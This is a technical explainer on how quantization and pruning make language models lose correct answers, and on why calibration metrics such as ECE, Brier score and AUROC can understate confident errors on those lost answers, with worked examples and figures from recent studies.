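# Confidence and calibration of compressed language models on answers they have lost

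## What does it mean for a compressed model to lose an answer and stay confident?

A large language model generates text by calculating with billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Storing and multiplying them takes a lot of memory and energy, so people who run models on limited hardware often compress the models first, by storing each weight less precisely or deleting some of the weights. The compressed model usually scores close to the original, called the base model, on standard tests. But it gets some questions wrong that the base model answered correctly, and it may give those wrong answers with considerable confidence.

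Direct evidence on that confidence is recent and limited. In an August 2026 preprint, *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues measured it on three open-weight models with 8 to 9 billion parameters each: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-it.

### From weights to an answer

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until it adds a token that marks the end.

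Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*. The first step might give "Mary" a probability of 0.9. The second step, after "Mary", might give "Shelley" 0.4 and spread the rest over other surnames. Under the common "greedy" setting, the program always picks the most probable token, so it prints "Mary Shelley" whether the second probability was 0.4 or 0.99, and the reader can't tell which it was. A small change in the probabilities often leaves the answer the same, but it can change the answer when the top two candidates have similar probabilities.

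*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) contrasts language models with classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model produces a new probability distribution at every token, so anyone measuring its confidence has to decide how to combine them, whereas a classifier has only one.

### What quantization and pruning do to the weights

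Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the number of values that can be encoded from 65,536 to 16, so the weights have to be rounded. If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, a simple 4-bit scheme divides the range into steps of 0.10 and stores each weight as a whole number of steps from −7 to 7. A weight of 0.337 is 3.37 steps, so the computer stores 3 and later reads it back as 0.30. A weight of 0.04 becomes zero. If the largest weight were 2.10, the steps would be 0.30 wide and a weight of 0.14 would also become zero, which is why most schemes give each small group its own step size. Wu and colleagues used groups of 128 weights for three of their four quantization methods. All four methods were "weight-only", meaning they compress the stored weights but not the intermediate values of the calculation. At 4 bits, a model of 8 billion weights shrinks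 from about 16 gigabytes to a little over 4.

Plain rounding, or round-to-nearest, rounds each weight separately. Many other methods run sample text through the model and choose new weights that change its internal results on that text as little as possible. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed models on financial tasks, compares round-to-nearest with GPTQ, a widely used method that relies on such a sample. Both produce the same 4-bit format, but they seem to reduce performance most on different kinds of tasks. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the sample may not be the cause. Still, "4-bit" alone doesn't fully describe a compressed model.

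Compression papers call this sample text "calibration data", but calibration has an unrelated meaning in the study of confidence. There, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Wu and colleagues use the word in both senses. They quantized models using 128 "calibration samples" from C4, a large collection of web text, and later set aside a fifth of their test questions as a "calibration split" to learn how a model's raw confidence relates to its accuracy. "Compression sample" is a clearer name for the C4 text, and "recalibration" for what the split makes possible.

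Pruning removes weights instead of rounding them, and it comes in three main forms:

- *Single weights.* At 50% sparsity, half of the weights in the treated parts of the model become zero. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest. WANDA, another method, also takes into account how strong a signal each weight receives on the compression sample, so that a small weight on a busy connection can survive.
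- *Fixed patterns.* A 2:4 pattern keeps two of every four consecutive weights and a 4:8 pattern keeps four of every eight. Both delete half, but 2:4 leaves less choice. If three important weights sit in the same group of four, one of them has to go.
- *Whole layers.* A model is a stack of similar blocks, each of which takes in the output of the one below. ShortGPT, a method of this type, deletes the blocks whose output differs least from their input. Wu and colleagues removed between 5% and 25% of the blocks this way.

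None of the pruned models were retrained afterwards, though retraining could have repaired part of the damage. "Compression" can also mean shortening a model's input or the cached results of earlier context, but that leaves the weights unchanged.

### When an answer counts as lost

Finding lost answers requires asking the original and compressed models the same questions and checking each response against a reference answer. One of the two question sets Wu and colleagues used is PopQA, which has about 14,000 factual questions built from the Wikidata knowledge base. The models answer from memory, and a response counts as correct if it contains any accepted answer. Each question then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether each model answered it correctly.

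| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model right** | Retained answer | Lost answer |
| **Base model wrong** | Gained answer | Wrong in both, with the same error or a new one |

An answer is called "lost" based only on the model's output. The fact may still be recoverable from the weights by rephrasing the question, and a marking rule that looks for particular strings can mark a correct answer wrong if it is worded unexpectedly.

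A change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the number of answers gained and the number lost. *HiFA4* (2026), which presents a 4-bit method for one part of the model's calculation, calls these numbers "Quant Helps" and "Quant Hurts". The change in accuracy over N questions is (Helps − Hurts) / N. Suppose a base model gets 300 of 1,000 questions right, and compression loses 60 of those answers and gains 50 others. Accuracy falls only from 30% to 29%, although the model has lost a fifth of its original correct answers.

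On multiple-choice tests, the answers a model loses under compression are often nearly offset by the ones it gains, and *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains why. When a model is right, its chosen option tends to lead the runner-up by a wide margin, so a small disturbance rarely changes the choice. Wrong choices have thinner margins and change more often. With four options, a wrong choice that changes has about a one-in-three chance of becoming right, and in practice somewhat better. The numbers of answers gained and lost end up roughly equal. Free-text questions have no short list of options, so lucky gains are probably less common there.

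A model's answers can change between two runs even without compression. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) compares the effects of compression with those of switching the software that runs the model, restarting it, or processing questions in different batches. A careful paired test holds these conditions constant or checks how often two runs of the base model differ. The paper also found that, in one model, questions on which the original gave its top option a probability below 0.7 made up 16.3% of the set but accounted for 86% and 90% of the changed answers under two 4-bit formats. Only 11 of the changes under the first format came from the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident. These figures describe the original model's confidence in its old answers, so the compressed model's confidence in its new answers must be measured separately.

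### Three signals of confidence

"Confidence" can refer to three different things. The first is sequence confidence, which comes straight from the token probabilities. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, it is

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

The product is the probability of the whole answer. It tends to shrink as the answer gets longer, so the exponent 1/T corrects for length. "Mary Shelley", with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, has a probability of 0.36 and a sequence confidence of 0.6. Three tokens at 0.6 each have a probability of only 0.216, but taking the cube root gives the same sequence confidence of 0.6.

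This number measures how probable a string of words is after a particular prompt, which differs from the probability that the answer is true. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average score for the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 with the prompt that had produced them. A raw score of 0.6 therefore cannot be read as a 60% chance of being right. For this reason, Wu and colleagues recalibrated their scores. For each compressed model, they fitted a rising curve from raw confidence to the observed share of right answers, and they report the confidence values from that curve.

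Stated confidence is the percentage or phrase, such as "almost certain", that a model gives when asked how sure it is. It is useful in practice because most deployed models do not expose token probabilities, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes, but in small models it carries little information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion weights report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, when the prompt simply asks for a percentage. All three models in the compression study fall in that size range. The form of the request also matters. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), one model was tested in situations that called for uncertainty and wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain,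 and 80% when it had to give a number.

The third signal is the assured tone of an answer when the user hasn't asked how confident the model is. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) classified the wording of five open models' answers to 142 factual questions, each asked in a complete and an incomplete form. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Only 2.1% used emphatic words like "definitely", and most of the other unhedged errors were plain statements. The models hedged more often when wrong than when right (24.7% against 11.1%), but wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of just 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found in experiments that people who read models' ordinary explanations of multiple-choice answers generally overestimated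 how accurate the answers were.

These signals are not interchangeable. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-based confidence on the same questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence in three models. However, those models had reasoned in writing before choosing an option, which pushes up the probability of the final letter. For lost answers, only sequence confidence has been measured directly. Wu and colleagues did not ask their models for a percentage or code how the answers sounded.

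### Why models answer anyway, and how sure they are before compression

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing both push models to guess rather than decline when they have no good answer. Learning to predict the next word creates statistical pressure towards plausible errors wherever a model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who optimize for test scores end up with models that guess. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent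 answers, so training on their ratings rewards confidence and fluency.

Models can behave better than these incentives encourage. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that such errors are avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain. In practice, models abstain inconsistently. When Sadi and colleagues removed the key reference from a question, leaving one such as "Of which tribe was this chief?", the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and answered the rest of the time.

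Uncompressed models are already miscalibrated. Michael and colleagues asked 11 of them, mostly commercial systems from 2024 and 2025 such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to state the probability that their answers were right. Across six question sets, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%. The gap depended strongly on difficulty. Most models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions and overconfident on hard logic problems. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

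One test isolates difficulty by having a model guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, then state the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real chance. At the 1-year margin, the models' stated confidence was 34.2% and the real chance was 9.6%. At 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Stated confidence rose as the margin widened, but much less than the real chance did. It followed the real chance much more closely in models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.48 for the others.

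One of the 11 was the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, which is also a base model in the compression study. On the life-expectancy test, the uncompressed model's average confidence was 59.9%, but its accuracy was 48.4%. Overconfidence in a compressed copy would therefore prove little about compression unless someone had also tested the original on the same questions.

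## What do calibration measures show about lost answers, and what do they hide?

The usual measures for comparing a compressed model's confidence with the base model's summarize confidence over many answers. They measure two properties, calibration and discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model can have one without the other. Neither property is specific to lost answers, because the standard formulas don't use the base model's answers.

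In the formulas below, N is the number of answers, cᵢ is the model's confidence in answer i, and zᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### What ten confident errors do to each measure

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. It has a confidence of 0.9 in 500 of them and gets 450 right, and it has a confidence of 0.3 in the other 500 and gets 150 right. This model is perfectly calibrated. Compression then changes ten of the right answers at 0.9 confidence to wrong ones and leaves every confidence value the same.

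Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Before compression, both gaps are zero. After compression, the upper bin has 88% accuracy and 90% confidence, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01.

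That number is small because an answer that turns wrong lowers its bin's accuracy by 1/n_b, and the bin has a weight of n_b/N. The answer therefore can't change ECE by more than 1/N, however confident the model was. ECE can even improve. If 460 of the 500 answers at 0.9 had been right at the start, the model would have been slightly underconfident, with an ECE of 0.01, and the same ten losses would have brought ECE down to zero.

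Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an extreme case, in which a wrong answer at full confidence shares a bin with a right answer at zero confidence. Average confidence and accuracy are both one half, so the bin adds nothing to ECE.

Adaptive calibration error, or ACE, uses bins that hold equal numbers of answers instead of covering equal ranges of confidence. With M bins, it is

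ACE = (1/M) × Σ |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

This helps when most answers fall in a narrow range, but the limit of 1/N per lost answer still applies. The choice of bins can matter a lot or hardly at all. *Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022) found little difference between the two kinds of bin on question answering. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) reports an ECE of 2.59 percentage points and an ACE of 5.46 for one recalibrated image classifier. The number of bins also affects the score. A smoothed version of ECE avoids that choice but, according to *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026), keeps ECE's other main drawbacks.

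The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

When a right answer at 0.9 confidence becomes wrong, its contribution to the Brier score rises from 0.01 to 0.81. Losing an answer at an unchanged confidence c changes its contribution by c² − (1 − c)² = 2c − 1. The score therefore worsens when the lost answer's confidence is above 0.5, stays the same at 0.5 and improves below 0.5. Wu and colleagues report a median confidence of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for answers lost under milder compression, and losses in that range barely change the score.

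AUROC measures discrimination. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score depends only on how the confidence values rank the answers. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) prove in *Beyond ECE* that any strictly increasing transformation of those values leaves AUROC unchanged, so it doesn't show whether answers given with 0.9 confidence are correct 90% of the time.

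The risk-coverage curve describes what happens when a system shows only answers above some confidence threshold t:

coverage(t) = share of all answers with cᵢ ≥ t

risk(t) = share of those answers that are wrong

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve matches a common use of confidence scores, described by Kang and colleagues, in which answers are flagged if their uncertainty is above a set threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 lets through half of the answers, and the share of wrong answers among them rises from 10% to 12%.

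*Beyond ECE* also proposes the Calibrated Size Ratio, which reacts more strongly to confident errors. It sums 1/(1 − cᵢ) over all wrong answers and divides by N. Perfect calibration gives a ratio of 1. A wrong answer at 0.9 confidence adds 10/N and one at 0.99 adds 100/N, whereas ECE would count the two errors about equally. Martin-Maroto and colleagues show that a set of confidence values can have an ECE below 1/N and still have an arbitrarily large ratio.

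| Measure | Before compression | After ten losses at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| ACE, two bins | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.158 |
| AUROC | 0.813 | 0.800 |
| Risk at 50% coverage | 10% | 12% |
| Risk at full coverage | 40% | 41% |
| Calibrated Size Ratio | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Every measure in the table moves slightly in the right direction. But gained answers can offset lost ones in these measures, as they do in accuracy. If compression also turned ten of the wrong answers at 0.9 confidence into right ones, every measure would return to its original value.

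### A model can reach zero ECE by saying the same thing every time

A model can easily get a perfect ECE with confidence that doesn't depend on the question. If it is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, its only occupied bin has no gap between confidence and accuracy. But its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair of answers is tied in confidence, and no threshold can separate better answers from worse ones. In the example above, replacing the two confidence levels with a constant 0.6 would leave ECE at zero but raise the Brier score from 0.15 to 0.24.

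Chidambaram and Ge tried this on an image classifier with an accuracy of 85.14%. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as its confidence in every prediction on 40,000 others. ECE fell from 9.42 to 0.18 percentage points, compared with 2.59 for a standard recalibration method. The Brier score, on the same scale of 100, worsened from 22.73 to 27.51. Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting a measure such as the Brier score alongside ECE. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, describes nearly the same method and calls it "absurd" because it discards everything that distinguishes one prediction from another.

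Less extreme versions of this problem occur in language models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for well-calibrated stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model kept using a few dominant confidence values and shifted between them until its average confidence was about right. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, altered internal components of a 3-billion-weight Llama model to lower its stated confidence on PopQA. The intervention with the lowest ECE, 0.018, had a Brier score of 0.161. Another setting had a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146.

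A formula known as the Murphy decomposition explains how the two scores can disagree. It splits the Brier score of binned answers into three parts:

Brier = reliability error − resolution + a(1 − a)

Reliability error is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over the bins, and is closely related to ECE. Resolution measures how far the bins' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy a, so a constant confidence has no resolution. The last term depends only on accuracy. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three confidence signals had ECEs of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart statistically. Yet the signal based on a model's behaviour had more than twice the resolution of its stated confidence. Each signal's pooled ECE comes from a somewhat different set of questions, so the match is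 only approximate.

### What recalibration changes

Recalibration changes the confidence values but leaves the model's weights alone.

Temperature scaling does this with a single number, τ. If a model gives option j a raw score s_j, its adjusted probability is

p_j = exp(s_j / τ) / Σ exp(s_k / τ)

where the sum runs over all options k. With two options scored 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 0.88 at τ = 1, 0.73 at τ = 2 and 0.60 at τ = 5. The order of the options stays the same, so the chosen answer and the accuracy do too.

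Much of the improvement in ECE can come from lowering confidence on all answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found that fitted temperatures were mostly between 5 and 10, which brought average confidence closer to accuracy but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. In one of the question-answering systems that Si and colleagues tested, temperature scaling cut ECE from 48.2 to 2.7 percentage points. Their own measure, MacroCE, did not improve, going from 44.2 to 44.4. It averages, with equal weight, how far confidence falls short of 1 on right answers and how high it is on wrong ones.

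Isotonic regression, the method that Wu and colleagues used, allows a curve of any shape as long as it never falls. Among all such curves f, it picks the one that minimizes

Σ (f(cᵢ) − zᵢ)²

A simple procedure finds it by sorting the answers from lowest to highest raw confidence and marking each one 1 if right or 0 if wrong. Starting with each answer as its own group, it merges any group that has a higher average than the next with that next group, gives both their joint average, and repeats until the averages never fall. Five answers that run wrong, right, wrong, right, right get adjusted confidences of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The resulting curve is a staircase, and all raw scores on one step get the same adjusted confidence. These new ties can change AUROC slightly, which a strictly rising curve would not do.

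An adjusted confidence of 0.5 on a lost answer means that about half of the compressed model's answers with similar raw scores were right. Each compressed model has its own curve for adjusting raw scores, so the same adjusted confidence can correspond to different raw scores in two models.

Recalibration also affects ECE. Once each model's scores have been recalibrated separately, ECE mostly measures how well the fitted curve works on the remaining questions, and it is little guide to how overconfident the model was before. Under extreme compression, there are also few right answers to fit the curve to. Fitting on a fifth of PopQA uses about 2,800 questions, and a model with 1% accuracy answers fewer than 30 of them correctly.

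Reusing the base model's curve would avoid that shortage, but the curve could be wrong for the compressed model. If raw scores near 0.8 corresponded to 70% accuracy before compression and 50% afterwards, the old curve would still map them to 70%.

### Why a calibrated model can look overconfident on lost answers

When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 0.6 confidence, 40% of them should be wrong. Lost answers are all wrong by definition, so their accuracy is zero and any confidence in them looks excessive, even if the model is well calibrated.

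Take a compressed model that gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.6, of which 60 are right, and another 100 at 0.1, of which 10 are right. Its ECE is zero. It has made 130 errors, 40 at the higher confidence and 90 at the lower. Now bring in the base model's results, and suppose it was right on 30 of the first 40 errors and on 10 of the other 90. The compressed model has then lost 40 answers, and its mean confidence in them is

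(30 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.1) / 40 = 0.475

This model's median confidence in answers it has lost is 0.6, which might sound alarming even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

The high figure comes from how lost answers are selected. They are the errors on questions that the base model could answer, and a compressed copy that shares most of the original's structure will probably be more confident on those questions than on ones neither model could answer. Across all 130 errors, the mean confidence is only 0.25. The size of this effect depends on the model and the compression method.

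*Beyond ECE* shows that if the Calibrated Size Ratio is 1, the mean confidence on wrong answers cannot exceed the model's overall accuracy. In the example, accuracy is 0.35, and mean confidence is 0.25 on all wrong answers and 0.475 on the lost answers. The lost answers can exceed the limit because it applies to all errors together, not to a subset chosen by looking at another model. Confidence on lost answers that is higher than the model's accuracy therefore does not prove miscalibration.

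It can still measure harm. A filter that blocks every answer with confidence below 0.5 would let through 100 of the 200 answers. Of these, 40 are wrong, and the base model got 30 of those 40 right. Replacing the base model with the compressed one would therefore add 30 errors that pass the filter, whatever the ECE. For this purpose, the number of lost answers above the threshold is more useful than an average. The median of 0.6 also does not show that a quarter of the lost answers are at 0.1, where the filter catches them.

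### How collapse can improve a calibration score

Compression strong enough to destroy a model's ability to answer may also lower its confidence, and this can make its expected calibration error (ECE) look better. Suppose a base model has an accuracy of 26% and gives every answer a confidence of 31%. Its ECE is the difference, 0.05. If severe compression reduces its accuracy to 1% and its confidence to 3%, its ECE falls to 0.02 even though it has lost nearly all its correct answers.

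The figures after compression resemble those of a Llama model that Wu and colleagues tested. With 2-bit GPTQ, its accuracy fell from 26.0% to 1.05%, and its median confidence on lost answers was near 0.03 for both well-known and obscure entities. Wu and colleagues warn that some of the largest falls in ECE in their study occurred in models that had collapsed in this way.

The Brier score does not solve this problem. For a model with accuracy a and the same confidence q in every answer, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive both scores in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*:

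ECE = |a − q|

Brier = q² + a(1 − 2q)

In the example the Brier score falls from 0.195 to 0.010, an even bigger apparent improvement. Most of it comes from the term a(1 − a) in the Murphy decomposition, which is small whenever a model is nearly always wrong, since its errors are then easy to predict. One correction is to divide by that term:

skill = 1 − Brier / (a(1 − a))

A constant confidence equal to accuracy has a skill score of zero. The score here falls from about −0.01 to −0.04, so the collapsed model does slightly worse than that baseline. AUROC is 0.5 in both cases because confidence never varies. The collapse is visible in accuracy, or risk at full coverage, with errors rising from 74% to 99%.

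Differences in accuracy can distort ECE in either direction, even without any collapse. If an overconfident model loses accuracy but assigns confidence exactly as before, the ECE of its raw confidence rises. In 40 comparisons between pairs of models, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between differences in accuracy and differences in ECE. Once they controlled for accuracy, the model that had looked better calibrated often no longer did. They compared small models with large ones, and models with and without step-by-step reasoning, rather than originals with compressed copies, but accuracy affects the ECE calculation in the same way.

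One of their remedies is to reweight the more accurate model's answers. If the base model has an accuracy of 30% and the compressed model 24%, each right answer from the base model gets a weight of 24/30 = 0.8 and each wrong one a weight of 76/70 ≈ 1.09. Both models then have an effective accuracy of 24%, so accuracy doesn't explain any remaining difference in ECE. A second, stricter remedy keeps only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong, which was typically 78% of the questions in their experiments. It is less useful for studying compression because it discards every lost answer.

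### Three comparisons that put lost answers in context

A single figure for confidence on lost answers needs a comparison. Wu and colleagues report this figure for facts of different popularity, along with loss rates and ECE, but they do not report a matching figure for other kinds of answers. The model with 40 lost answers shows what such figures can look like when calibration is perfect. For simplicity, we assume that the base model was also right on all 70 questions that the compressed model gets right.

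| Group | Answers at 0.6 | Answers at 0.1 | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained answers | 60 | 10 | 0.53 |
| Lost answers | 30 | 10 | 0.48 |
| Wrong in both models | 10 | 80 | 0.16 |

Comparing confidence on lost and retained answers tests whether it can be used to detect a loss. The base model answered every question in both groups correctly, so the groups differ only in whether the compressed model still does. Mean confidence is similar in the two groups, and the AUROC for separating them is only 0.55, compared with 0.77 over all 200 answers. The overall figure is higher mainly because it includes 80 low-confidence errors that both models make, which are easy to detect and unrelated to compression. A compressed model can therefore have a good overall AUROC even when its confidence barely distinguishes lost answers from retained ones.

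On the 110 questions that the base model got right, the compressed model is right 64% of the time and has a mean confidence of 51%. It is therefore underconfident on this group as a whole, although it looks overconfident if we consider only the 40 questions it got wrong.

Comparing lost answers with errors that both models make shows whether the new errors are harder to catch than the old ones. Accuracy is zero in both groups, so it can't explain a difference in confidence. In the example, confidence is 0.48 on lost answers and 0.16 on shared errors, and a filter set to block the old errors would miss most of the new ones. But questions that the base model could answer are likely to be about better-known subjects, which alone could raise confidence. Comparing questions of similar popularity, or on which the base model had similar confidence, would reduce this problem. If the compressed model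 is more confident than the base model on questions that neither can answer, compression has probably raised confidence in general, not just on lost answers.

The most direct comparison follows each question from one model to the other:

change in confidence = compressed model's confidence − base model's confidence

Comparing confidence on the same question before and after compression controls for the question's wording and popularity. Suppose average confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.60 on lost answers and from 0.70 to 0.65 on retained ones. Only the extra 0.05 drop on lost answers is a sign of the loss, because confidence also fell by 0.05 on retained answers. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* found that compression mostly changes answers in which the base model had little confidence, so lost answers will tend to start lower than retained ones. A fair test would therefore match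 lost answers with retained answers that started at the same level. It would also report the change in raw confidence, because separate recalibration curves can make confidence appear to change when only the curve has changed.

The two confidence values for a lost answer are still hard to compare because they belong to different answers. The base model's value is for the right answer, and the compressed model's is for the wrong one that replaced it. For comparisons between models in general, Yang and colleagues suggest collecting the answers from both and having each model score all of them. Applied to a lost answer, with the same prompt each time, this would show how much confidence the compressed model still assigns to the right answer. If it gives 0.50 to its new answer and 0.45 to the old one, a small disturbance may have been enough to change which ranked first. If it gives 0.50 and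 0.01, the old answer is no longer a serious candidate for that prompt, and a near-tie is a less plausible explanation for the model's confidence in the new one.

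## How many answers does compression cost, and which ones?

When Wu and colleagues mildly compressed the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, it lost 22% to 35% of its correct answers on PopQA questions. Under severe compression, it lost nearly all of them. The share lost depends heavily on the model, the compression method and the questions. The drop in accuracy understates the loss because compression also turns some wrong answers into right ones.

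### Three models at 35 settings each

The study covers 11 compression methods. Four of them, GPTQ, AWQ, OmniQuant and AQLM, are quantization methods, each run at 4, 3 and 2 bits. AWQ protects the weights that matter most to the model's internal signals. OmniQuant learns where to cut off extreme weights before rounding. AQLM replaces small groups of weights with entries from a codebook.

Magnitude pruning, WANDA and SparseGPT each removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the weights in the pruned parts of the model. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. WANDA and SparseGPT also ran with the fixed 4:8 and 2:4 patterns. The last two methods, ShortGPT and importance-aware layer dropping, removed 5% to 25% of a model's layers. Importance-aware layer dropping scores layers by the size of their weights and by how much they change the signal passing through them, and it is biased toward deleting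 layers near the middle.

That makes 35 settings per model and 105 combinations of model and setting for each question set. Wu and colleagues left out another method, SliceGPT, because it ruined two of the three models at every strength they tried.

They sorted PopQA's questions by how often people view the Wikipedia page of each question's subject, then split them into three equal groups. "Head" facts concern the best-known subjects, "middle" facts concern less well-known ones, and "tail" facts concern the most obscure. The second question set, Head-to-Tail, has 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general knowledge. It uses the same three groups but ranks subjects by signals such as page traffic and ratings. The models answered both sets from memory.

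### Loss rates from mild to severe compression

The table gives Llama's loss rates at eight of the settings. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. Llama's perplexity before compression was 7.13.

| Setting | Answers lost, PopQA | Answers lost, Head-to-Tail | Perplexity |
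|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 22.3% | 26.3% | 8.45 |
| WANDA, 30% of weights removed | 22.6% | 26.5% | 9.29 |
| ShortGPT, 5% of layers removed | 35.0% | 46.7% | 9.89 |
| AQLM, 4-bit | 56.5% | 67.8% | 8.45 |
| AQLM, 3-bit | 73.1% | 90.1% | 11.32 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 59.2% | 73.3% | 11.57 |
| GPTQ, 2-bit | 97.3% | 99.8% | 1,612.65 |
| WANDA, 70% of weights removed | 98.7% | 100.0% | 236.88 |

The paper defines these percentages in two conflicting ways. Its formula divides lost answers by all questions in a group, but its appendix describes the rate as a share of previously correct answers. Only the appendix's definition fits the data. The uncompressed Llama answered 26.0% of PopQA correctly, so it could not have lost answers to more than 26.0% of all questions, yet the reported rate is already 35.0% with 5% of the layers removed. A loss rate of 22.3% therefore means about 6 lost answers per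 100 questions asked (0.223 × 26.0 = 5.8).

Models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in factual recall. At 4 bits, Llama had the same perplexity with GPTQ and AQLM, but it lost two and a half times as many PopQA answers with AQLM. AQLM also lost more answers at 3 bits than at 2, which is unexpected because 3 bits can store more detail. AQLM's results may partly reflect how Wu and colleagues configured it.

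The same compression method also affects models very differently. With importance-aware layer dropping at ratios up to 20%, Qwen lost between 20.6% and 24.3% of its PopQA answers, while Llama lost between 42.7% and 78.9%. Across all three models, PopQA losses ranged from 7.5% to 56.5% at each method's mildest setting and from 24.3% to 99.4% at its strongest. These ranges overlap so much that a label such as "mild" or "4-bit" is a poor guide to how many answers a particular model will lose.

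The loss rates near 100% come from collapsed models, which nobody would use. The losses of 20% to 35% matter more in practice because they occur at compression settings where standard scores still look acceptable.

### How accuracy can stay level while answers change

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* introduced the term "flips" for answers that compression changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Flips don't include wrong answers that change to different wrong answers. On multiple-choice tests, including these would raise the count by 20% to 40%.

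Anyone who knows the flip rate and the change in accuracy can work out how many answers a model lost and gained:

lost = (flips − change in accuracy) / 2

gained = (flips + change in accuracy) / 2

The four quantities are percentages of all questions. The table applies the formulas to results from the study, which tested models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and one from Cohere. MMLU is a four-option test of academic subjects, TriviaQA asks trivia questions with free-text answers, and GSM8K consists of math word problems.

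| Model and compression | Test | Change in accuracy | Flips | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat, 4-bit GPTQ | MMLU | −0.6 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, 4-bit | TriviaQA | −1.2 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, 8-bit | GSM8K | −0.3 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Cohere model, 8-bit | GSM8K | 0.0 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Compressing the Cohere model to an 8-bit format, which is usually considered safe, left its accuracy exactly the same but flipped one answer in eight. Pruning can have a similar effect. As the researchers removed more weights from a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 with WANDA, flips rose steadily while accuracy on MMLU barely changed.

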